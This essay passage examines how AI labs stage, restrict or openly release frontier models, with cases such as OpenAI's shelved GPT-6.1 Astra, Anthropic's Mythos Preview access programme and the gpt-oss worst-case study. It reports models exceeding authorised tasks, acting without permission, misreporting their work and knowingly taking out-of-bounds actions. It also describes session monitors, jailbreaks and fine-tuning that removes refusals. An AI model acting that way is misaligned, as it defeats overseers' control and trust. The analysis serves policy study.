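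OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions over long sessions, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. It then replayed some of the tasks in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI says the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour and missed only low-severity cases. The company then restored limited access and has reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks since.

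This case supports the argument for staging better than GPT-2 does. The early stage exposed problems that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company stopped. But outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's own account of how well the repair worked. OpenAI gave no figure, so "considerably more" could mean a rise from 20 to 60 per cent or from 70 to 95. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have shut down every process the model had permission to stop. It failed only because it timed out. If luck of that kind contributed to the low rating, the rating is weak evidence of how severe future misses would be.

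Limiting the model to internal use didn't keep all of its work inside the lab either. OpenAI quickly closed the model's contest entry, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record-setting entries credited it. Pausing the model couldn't undo what it had published. Outsiders could see this episode but not the internal sessions around it. They learned about the pause only after it was over, and might never have learned of it without OpenAI's account, because a lab can stop and restart internal use without telling anyone unless the law requires a report.

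### GPT-6.1 Astra, the release that did not happen

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October through ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised tasks and telling users accurately what it had done (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

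In some tests the model carried on without asking permission or used outside tools when that was unsafe. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI had also made progress on "laziness", a model's tendency to give up on hard tasks. The two findings may well be connected, because training a model to persist can also teach it to keep going when it should stop and ask. Much the same happened with the long-running model earlier in the year.

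The decision is some evidence that a leading lab will stop when its tests go badly. OpenAI gave up a flagship product the day before its annual developer conference, and lost sales and publicity by doing so. But it also had a commercial reason to stop. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its own work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and customers would soon have complained. The decision would be stronger evidence of caution if customers had loved the model and it had endangered only other people.

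The public learned the general reasons but very little it could check. Jain told the *Wall Street Journal* that GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The newspaper did not say which ones, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Without the names of the tests, both models' scores and the score OpenAI requires, readers cannot judge whether the company was strict or merely avoided an obvious disaster.

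Outsiders have better figures for the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release. UK AISI tested it in simulated hacking exercises without OpenAI's standard safeguards. The model completed an unauthorised attack through the software supply chain, by tampering with code other programs rely on, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway. These results don't establish that the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra would have done worse still, because its two bad results may have come from quite different tests.

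So the public has more precise information about the misbehaviour of a model on sale than about one that OpenAI considered unfit to sell. This is predictable, because labs normally publish a system card when they release a model, and a cancelled model is never released. The lab still has the cancelled model's weights, though, and can keep using the model internally or train its successor from it. Anthropic published a full system card for Claude Mythos Preview without making the model generally available. OpenAI could do the same for GPT-6.1 Astra, and the test results would be of little use to anyone planning misuse because there would be no public model to attack.

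## Access for vetted users only

A lab that won't release a model to everyone can still let some people use it. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) sets out the theory behind this. A model's files are both a tool and information that people can copy and study. A developer that publishes the files gives away both. If it instead keeps the files on its own servers and answers requests through an interface, people can use the tool without getting the information. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens only certain rooms in a building.

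Publishing only part of a model doesn't give its developer the same control as structured access. Microsoft researchers worried that their chatbot DialoGPT produced offensive text, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to generate text. People then either couldn't use the chatbot at all or found substitute code online and had the complete chatbot. Withholding different files wouldn't have limited them to harmless text. By Shevlane's definition, the staged release of GPT-2 was not structured access either, because people could download each version.

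### What an interface lets a developer do

| Control | What the developer does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Records requests and looks for misuse | A harmful request can look like ordinary work |
| Limits | Blocks some requests, caps their number, or gives different users different functions | Users may find a prompt that gets past the block |
| Revocation | Closes an account or removes a function that proves dangerous | The user keeps whatever the model has already produced |
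| Vetting | Checks who users are and what they want before letting them in | An approved user may lie or lose control of an account |
| Protection against copying | Keeps the weights and restricts how many answers a user can collect to train an imitation | Someone may steal the weights |

Shevlane's main example is GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an interface from 2020. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It judged sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case, and it could change the rules later.

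Vetting matters most when people with good and bad purposes would make the same request. The maintainer of a program and an attacker may both ask a model to find a way into it, and a filter that checks only the request can't tell them apart. A developer that knows who is asking has a better chance of doing so. It can also connect misuse to a named person, which should deter some people. Vetting also requires someone to decide whom to trust.

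### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that would use it to secure software. It named 11 partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups.

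Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains why the company gave only vetted users access to the model. Anthropic believed that the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and that similar abilities would soon spread to developers who might not be careful with them. It wanted defenders to have a head start, and it did not yet have safeguards that could reliably block the most dangerous outputs.

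One example was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. Developers had fixed both before the announcement.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic declined to name the new organisations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

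The plan makes sense only if the model is as capable as Anthropic claimed and the partners fix their software before attackers get that model or an equivalent one.

### UK AISI's tests of the model

The best independent evidence on the model's abilities comes from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded 73 per cent of the time at expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

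A real attack requires many such steps in a row, so UK AISI also used a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which UK AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which includes industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial systems.

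UK AISI later tested a newer version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, these rates are imprecise. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

The simulated networks were also easier targets than many real ones. UK AISI gave the model access to the network, nobody defended it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once it had access, but was unsure whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding supports Anthropic's general warning but is narrower than Anthropic's claim about finding flaws in every major operating system.

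Some experts thought even the general warning was exaggerated. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier called Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and said it was "just not true" that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI, a research organisation, offers a partial explanation for such disagreements. Mythos Preview had two versions, and some people had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the weaker, early one, which was about as good at hacking, while the partners received the stronger one.

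UK AISI's simulations don't establish how well Mythos Preview finds unknown flaws in real software, and users' results vary. While testing the model, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl, received five findings. Garrity (2026) reports in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that three were false alarms, one was a harmless bug and one was a real vulnerability. Curl may have had fewer flaws left to find.

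### From flagged flaws to patches

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. The model finds possible flaws, but someone then has to reproduce each one, judge how serious it is and report it to the maintainers, who have to write a patch.

The early figures for checking come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. The totals for reports and patches come from Anthropic's dashboard, which Coopersmith (2026) quoted the next day in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a post to a security mailing list. The later figures come from the same dashboard, as updated on 2 November (Anthropic, 2026).

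| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws flagged | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

The November column counts findings by all Claude models, so the two columns are not strictly comparable. The stages also don't form a single sequence, because Anthropic sent many findings to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes at the maintainers' request. In May, these made up 1,129 of the 1,596 reports.

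The 90.6 per cent confirmation rate may not apply to all 23,019 possible flaws in May. People checked 1,752 of the 6,202 that the model had rated high or critical in severity, rather than a random sample of the total. Only 62.4 per cent of those checked were both real and that serious. Anthropic also counts a flaw as real if someone had already reported it or the maintainer is unlikely to fix it, for example because attackers can't normally reach the affected code.

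Garrity, who works for the security company VulnCheck, audited Anthropic's public records about five months into the project. Among the flaws that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, compared with 51.3 per cent for the maintainers. Maintainers know how people use their software, so their ratings are probably more accurate, although they may be reluctant to see their own code as dangerous.

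The records were also inconsistent. The dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, while the detailed list behind it showed 202. Garrity suspects that Anthropic compiled the list partly with AI and did not check it enough. VulnCheck sells information about software flaws and so competes for the same customers' attention, but anyone could have repeated his count.

Schneier complained that Anthropic was saying "trust us" when it refused to release details. Secrecy is reasonable while a flaw is unpatched. Anthropic's policy is to publish details 90 days after discovery or about 45 days after a patch, whichever comes first.

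In the meantime, Anthropic publishes a hash of each finding it has reported or plans to report. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can practically work out the text from the hash, but once Anthropic publishes the finding, anyone can compute the hash again and see whether it matches. A match proves that Anthropic has not changed the finding since it posted the hash, but not when it made the discovery. The dates come from the company's own records, and Garrity found that it had updated the list of hashes only twice, in bulk.

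By November the dashboard also listed dozens of publicly documented flaws in widely used software such as OpenSSL, nginx and the Linux kernel. This partly answers Schneier's complaint, because outsiders can study these cases. But they can't use them to estimate the quality of the thousands of findings that nobody has checked.

### Whether repair finishes first

The small number of patches fits two explanations that lead to opposite conclusions. Defenders may simply need more time, in which case Anthropic was right to keep the model from everyone else. Or the model may find flaws faster than people can repair them, in which case giving it to more partners mainly adds to the backlog of unrepaired flaws. Both explanations may be partly true.

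In May Anthropic said the count was low because most reports were recent and still within the 90-day period, and because it had probably missed patches that maintainers didn't announce. It also said that maintainers were overloaded and some had asked it to slow down.

By November, the first reason no longer explained the delay. The 90-day period had ended by 20 August for every report in the 22 May total, but in November Anthropic knew of only 629 patches. Even if all of them had fixed flaws reported by May, 967 of the 1,596, or about 61 per cent, would still have had no known patch. Some of the 967 were probably false alarms or flaws not worth fixing, since most of the early reports had gone out without an independent check.

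The better test is whether repairs are finished before other people have a similar model. On 2 June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have one within 6 to 12 months. On one measure, it took less time. In UK AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos Preview the institute tested.

Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of reports grew by 3,491, or about 21 a day, while known patches grew by 532, or a little over three a day. The backlog of reported flaws without a known patch therefore grew from 1,499 to 4,458. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it even if Anthropic sent no more reports. The true backlog is probably smaller, because Anthropic misses some patches and not every report needs one. Still, there is no sign in these figures that volunteers will finish before the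 window closes.

Companies that repair their own code have done much better. Mozilla fixed all 271 of its flaws, and a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual. In May, Anthropic reported that business customers had used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, compared with 97 patches for the open-source reports. Anthropic attributes the difference to these customers fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. The head start seems to have helped companies with paid engineers, though many of them could have made a good start with a public model.

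Attackers can find the unrepaired flaws independently, as other researchers have done with flaws Anthropic found. Garrity counted 18 flaws that had been fixed before Anthropic told the maintainers about them. Anthropic's knowledge of the unrepaired flaws does not necessarily make them more dangerous, since they existed already.

### Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the June order

On 9 June Anthropic announced a wider release, offering Fable 5 to the general public and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, to selected users. The two models have the same underlying capabilities, but Fable 5 has more safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

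A week earlier, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for such a release. It had also said that the hard part was making them both strong and precise. Fable 5 seems to have given up some of the precision. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes it as blocking dual-use cyber work, which could serve either defence or attack, and Anthropic says many users complained that its safeguards were too broad.

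Three days after the announcement, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the American use of export controls on AI.

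The administration cited national security and the fear that hostile users could get past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details, and that the company had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak (a way of getting round a model's safeguards). As Anthropic understood it, the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed turned up a few minor flaws that were already known, and the company says other public models, including GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak.

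Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. It said testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. It also argued that no company could promise a model without narrow jailbreaks, so the government's standard would stop nearly all new releases.

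That argument is strong if Anthropic has described the evidence correctly, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in describing it favourably, and the government gave outsiders no comparable account. The alleged jailbreak also shows why dual-use work is hard to police. The model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, and the person who asked for the fix then knows where the flaw is.

In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Anthropic announced that the controls on both models had been relaxed. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that the government had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, a claim too vague to check. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test new frontier models before release, and to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common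 scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

The suspension demonstrated revocation, one of the main advantages Shevlane claimed for structured access. But revocation takes a model away from defenders as well as attackers, and Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports frustration across the security industry. A hospital that uses a hosted model for its defence depends on the developer and the developer's government to keep it available.

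### From a guest list to an application form

Anthropic has since moved from an invitation list towards a licensing system. Since 6 October, security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access, each of which relaxes the safeguards on Anthropic's most capable models to a different degree. *Cyber Verification Program* (Anthropic, 2026) sets out the rules. Members of Project Glasswing move to the highest level.

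| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-ins and writing attack code | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
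| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations that apply for Red Team Access must vouch for background checks and company-controlled devices, and provide evidence that testing is their business, such as a professional accreditation or a redacted report from an earlier job. Anthropic normally keeps data on members' activity to look for misuse. It bans some activities at every level, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

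These checks should stop casual impostors but are less likely to stop a dishonest employee of a respectable firm, which is presumably why Anthropic also caps the number of users and keeps records.

Since August, companies on Anthropic's enterprise plan have been able to have Mythos 5 scan their code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't send the model their own requests. Anthropic considers this much safer than direct access, because a user who receives only a patch can't ask for an attack. Anthropic is probably right, and the method could reach far more defenders than vetting can. However, it suits routine repairs better than unusual investigations, where an expert needs to ask follow-up questions.

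OpenAI released its own restricted model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week after Mythos Preview, according to Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* (2026). It also runs a trusted-access programme for defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes selective access as a way for both labs to control their best hacking models while still selling them.

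OpenAI's later GPT-6 Astra raises the same problem as Fable 5. UK AISI got its worrying results for Astra in tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards, so they show the model's capabilities but not how much of them an ordinary customer could use. For both models, the public has to trust the company's own estimate of how well its safeguards work.

### How outsiders got in

Unauthorised users reached Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had been using the model ever since. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*, the group guessed the model's web address from Anthropic's naming habits, which it had learned about from an earlier data theft at the AI training company Mercor.

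The group reportedly used the model to build simple websites, not for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems and had no evidence that its own systems were affected.

Nobody is known to have obtained the weights, so Anthropic could still shut the group out, even though headlines called this a leak. The episode mainly damages the claim that a developer can monitor who uses its model. The group still had access when Bloomberg published its report two weeks after the launch, which would have been enough time to attack someone if it had wanted to.

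David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, said a leak "was bound to happen", because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also inferred that China must already have the model. He offered no direct evidence, though a government has more skill and more reason to seek access than a Discord group.

To illustrate his point, suppose that each partner has a 0.5 per cent chance of letting an outsider in each month, independently of the others. The chance of at least one breach in a month is about 22 per cent with 50 partners and about 63 per cent with 200. The true figures are unknown, and better security would lower them, but every new partner adds some risk. In this case the weak point was apparently a supplier, so even perfect vetting of the partners would not have helped.

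### Who gets protected, and who decides

When access is limited, someone has to choose which defenders get it first. Anthropic made that choice in April and didn't publish a full list of those it chose. Tech Brew, citing Axios, reports that the list apparently left out the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the American agency responsible for protecting critical systems, although the National Security Agency was already using the model. Anthropic was in a legal fight with the Trump administration at the time, but outsiders can't tell whether that, CISA's own wishes or something else explains the omission.

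In Anthropic's defence, a fix to widely used software protects everyone who installs it. A small clinic doesn't need Mythos Preview if its operating system, browser and database come from companies that have it. This is a good reason to start with organisations such as Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The argument is weaker for software that an organisation wrote for itself, and starting with the biggest companies gives them an advantage over smaller competitors that sell similar products.

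Foreign governments and companies have a further reason to worry, because the US government can cut off their access. All 11 partners Anthropic named at the launch are based in the United States. The June expansion brought in organisations from more than 15 countries, but ten days later the export-control order cut off every foreign user. Anthropic now reviews applications for Specialized Access in collaboration with the US government, so a European power company that wants to test its grid with that level of access may need approval from both Anthropic and the US government. The US government understandably cares who gets a powerful hacking tool, but other countries can just as reasonably hesitate to build their defences on it.

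Maintainers of small projects also waited for access to the model, but they may need time more. Anthropic scanned many of their projects, and they received more reports than they could handle. In August the company announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help such projects, partly to write patches and automate some of the work. It has also committed up to $15 million to American state, local, tribal and territorial governments, according to StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program*. Credits pay for the use of Claude, but volunteers still have to find time to decide whether a patch is safe.

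Money may matter more as models improve. UK AISI found that Mythos Preview got further the more text it processed, up to the limit of 100 million tokens (the word fragments in which labs measure use). At the prices Anthropic announced in April, that much text costs between $2,500 and $12,500, depending on how much of it the model writes. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) quotes the writer Drew Breunig, who concludes that defenders may have to spend more on finding flaws than attackers spend on exploiting them. If so, a fair selection process won't be enough for a project with no budget.

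Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives developers too much power. He replied that publishing a model distributes power less evenly than people assume. Users gain the freedom to use the model but no say in how others use it, and organisations that are already powerful may benefit most. When handcuffs become widely available, for example, the police gain more than the public does, because only the police may legally use them to arrest people.

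That point is fair for surveillance software but less convincing for a tool that finds flaws, since a lone programmer can use one to protect a project that no large company cares about. Shevlane's other reply, that someone other than the developer can make the rules, is stronger. For example, a government could set standards for who gets access, or a central body could host models from many developers and decide who may use what. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be the best home for large security projects. Under the October rules, Anthropic still decides who gets in, and an applicant it turns down can reapply to Anthropic after seven days.

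## Open weights and marginal risk

Anyone can use an open-weight model without applying for access. Once a lab publishes the weights, it can't turn users away or reverse the release. A lab that keeps its weights private can still publish them later.

### What the developer gives up

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists five ways in which open-weight models differ from closed ones. More people can get them, and users can alter them more deeply and run them on their own computers without sending data to the developer. The developer cannot see what people do with the model or withdraw it. It can ask hosting sites to remove the files, but people who already have copies can keep and share them.

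Repairs become harder too, because the lab can only release a corrected version and hope that people switch to it.

A model refuses dangerous requests because its developer trained it to, so someone else can train it not to. The usual method is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Even harmless examples can weaken a model's safeguards, so a company that adapts a model may remove them by accident, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. One skilled team can also strip out the safeguards and upload the altered model, so other attackers don't need to do the training themselves.

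Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, since fine-tuning can't easily add knowledge the model never had. But a user can still paste the missing information into a prompt or let the model search for it.

Licences offer little protection. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reports that Meta's open-weight models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's terms banned military use.

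### The case for openness and the case for caution

Safety research is one of the best reasons to publish weights. Researchers who have the weights can study a model's inner workings without the lab's permission, and the lab can't retire the model before another team repeats the experiment. Safeguards can also hinder legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated human behaviour, including toxic speech, and needed a model without safety filters.

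Open weights also help competition. Training Meta's Llama 2 models took 3.3 million hours of processor time, which would have cost about $6 million at the rental prices of early 2024. A small company that downloads the models avoids that expense, and a hospital can run them without sending patients' records to anyone. A government also can't easily cut off either user's access. The American order of June 2026 led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer, whereas a downloaded model would have kept running.

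Anyone can check whether an open-weight model behaves as its developer claims. Auditors can attack it with the same tools criminals would use, and publish what they find.

The first reason for caution about open weights is the risk of misuse. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) outlines how people could use open-weight models for disinformation, phishing and attacks on critical infrastructure. It also considers other ways to achieve the aims of open source, such as giving researchers deep access to a model without releasing the weights publicly.

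This case is much stronger because a lab can later release a harmless model it had kept closed, but nobody can recall a dangerous one after it is published. Testing doesn't remove the problem. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can reveal that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Defenders against hacking also have to guard every way in, while an attacker needs only one.

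Supporters of openness can reply that a lab offering "deep access" still decides who counts as a researcher. Kapoor and colleagues accept one argument on the other side, that open weights do little to reduce concentration in the market for the chips that run them. Much of the disagreement is about how much a particular release would let people do that they can't already do.

### Marginal risk, step by step

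That additional danger is the marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for assessing it, based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The table applies them to one of the paper's examples, sexual images of real people altered or generated without their consent.

| Step | What the analyst works out | Sexual images made without consent |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Threat | Who would cause the harm, and how | Individuals and online groups target people they know and public figures |
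| 2. Existing risk | How much harm occurs without open-weight models | People have long used Photoshop for this; users of one older Telegram bot made over 100,000 such images |
| 3. Existing defences | What already limits the harm | Social media sites can remove images, and a nonprofit coordinates takedowns |
| 4. Marginal risk | What open-weight models add | Users can fine-tune a model on a specific person, after which people without skills can use it |
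| 5. Ease of defence | Whether new defences could cope | Many image models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can remove them all, but websites can ban the specially tuned ones |
| 6. Uncertainty | What the answer depends on | Models already released stay in use, and small or encrypted platforms may not remove anything |

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk here is considerable and that defence looks hard. They concluded the opposite about using open-weight models to find software flaws. Attackers and defenders already had automated tools for that, defenders had better access to their own systems, and there was no known case of a malicious user succeeding with an open-weight model.

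That second conclusion now looks doubtful, though the method is still sound. It depended on the assumption, stated in step six, that more capable models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Two years later, Claude Mythos Preview was finding flaws faster than volunteers could patch them. That model is closed, but an analyst assessing an open-weight model with similar abilities today could hardly reuse the 2024 conclusion.

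Kapoor and colleagues also applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete. Most had described a threat without establishing how much open-weight models added to it. The incomplete studies therefore couldn't settle whether the danger was large or small.

The choice of baseline can determine the estimate of marginal risk. A model may add a lot to what an amateur can learn from a search engine, but almost nothing to what an open-weight model released last month offers. Zhang notes that analysts often struggle to agree on a baseline. Even a perfect estimate wouldn't be enough for a lab to decide whether to publish, because the six steps leave out the benefits of publishing and unforeseen dangers.

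### Small additions that add up

Suppose the best downloadable model lets an amateur complete 10 per cent of the steps in some dangerous task, and each new release raises that by 4 percentage points. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds little, but after ten releases the amateur can complete half of the steps. OpenAI's reasoning about GPT-2 had the same weakness when it compared each version only with the previous one.

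The argument for using marginal risk is that a lab controls only its own decision. If a public model already gets an amateur to 46 per cent, withholding one that gets them to 50 prevents little harm and can't undo the first nine releases. Defences may also improve in the meantime. Kapoor and colleagues don't require analysts to use the present as the baseline, so analysts could compare every release with one fixed date.

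A fixed baseline would reveal the accumulation of risk, but developers would also need an absolute limit to stop it. With a limit of 30 per cent, the fifth release in the example would just pass and the sixth would not. This works only if every developer respects the limit, because one that ignores it moves the baseline for all the others, who can then argue again that their own releases add little risk. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

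### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Other developers had usually tested how often a model refused unsafe requests before they published it, but those tests are of little use for predicting what happens after someone removes the refusals. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make the larger gpt-oss model.

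The team, all OpenAI employees, wanted to know whether fine-tuning could raise the model to the level the company calls "High" in biology or hacking. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. They assumed a skilled attacker who could spend at least a million dollars on computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

They first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Refusals fell almost to zero, and the model remained as capable as before. They then trained one version on biology, with a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. They compared these versions with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had judged to be below High.

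On OpenAI's own tests, the biology version scored one point higher than o3 in one case and lower in the others. It was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It generally scored higher than the other open-weight models, but on most tests at least one of them already scored close to the ordinary gpt-oss. The hacking version scored below o3 on every test, and no model got through the simulated networks without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open-weight models but did not substantially advance them. OpenAI used this result in deciding to publish.

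The comparison with other open-weight models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because the team didn't also fine-tune those models. But an attacker with better data or tools might have achieved better results with gpt-oss than the team did. An attacker could also keep trying. The team estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75 per cent of the professional-level hacking exercises. That many attempts would probably attract attention on a live network, but not if the attacker were searching a downloaded copy of a program for flaws.

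The model used for comparison, o3, was also less capable than the best closed models of the time. OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology, so a model could match o3 and still be well behind what the company was selling.

### What the outside reviewers changed

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its methods. They received a draft of the paper and unpublished details of the training, and could question the team for an hour. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the reviewers made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as most urgent.

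In making the changes, OpenAI clarified its assumptions about attackers with few resources, specified how well human experts did and reported refusals in more detail. It also tried stronger scaffolding, the software that helps a model use tools and work through a task, in its experiments. It published its reasons for rejecting the other three urgent recommendations.

The reviewers could suggest only a limited range of changes. METR (2025), which made 17 recommendations, says that OpenAI would consider only those it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. That limit would have ruled out a trial in which amateurs attempted real laboratory work over several months.

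OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company wanted a review of its methods because few outsiders have the equipment and expertise to repeat such large experiments. That is a fair reason, but it means the reviewers judged OpenAI's evidence and did not produce their own. Once the weights were public, anyone could fine-tune the model and test at least the parts of the study that needed fewer resources, but a bad result could no longer stop the release.

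### How far open-weight models lag behind

The results for gpt-oss soon stopped being a useful guide to newer models. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. The gap on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. It had widened slightly since October 2025.

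The lag in hacking is longer. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months, with Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. These estimates depend on how people run the models. Interconnects, an AI newsletter, points out that such comparisons use simple, standard setups rather than the programming tools that companies train their models to use. The real gap for a professional hacker could be larger or smaller.

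A closed lab that withholds a model can delay public access to the model's abilities by months, but probably not by years. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If open-weight developers stayed six or seven months behind, they would match it in October or November, when Anthropic's dashboard still listed thousands of reported flaws without a known patch. They may well take longer, since the average lag is a poor guide to how quickly others can match an unusually large advance.

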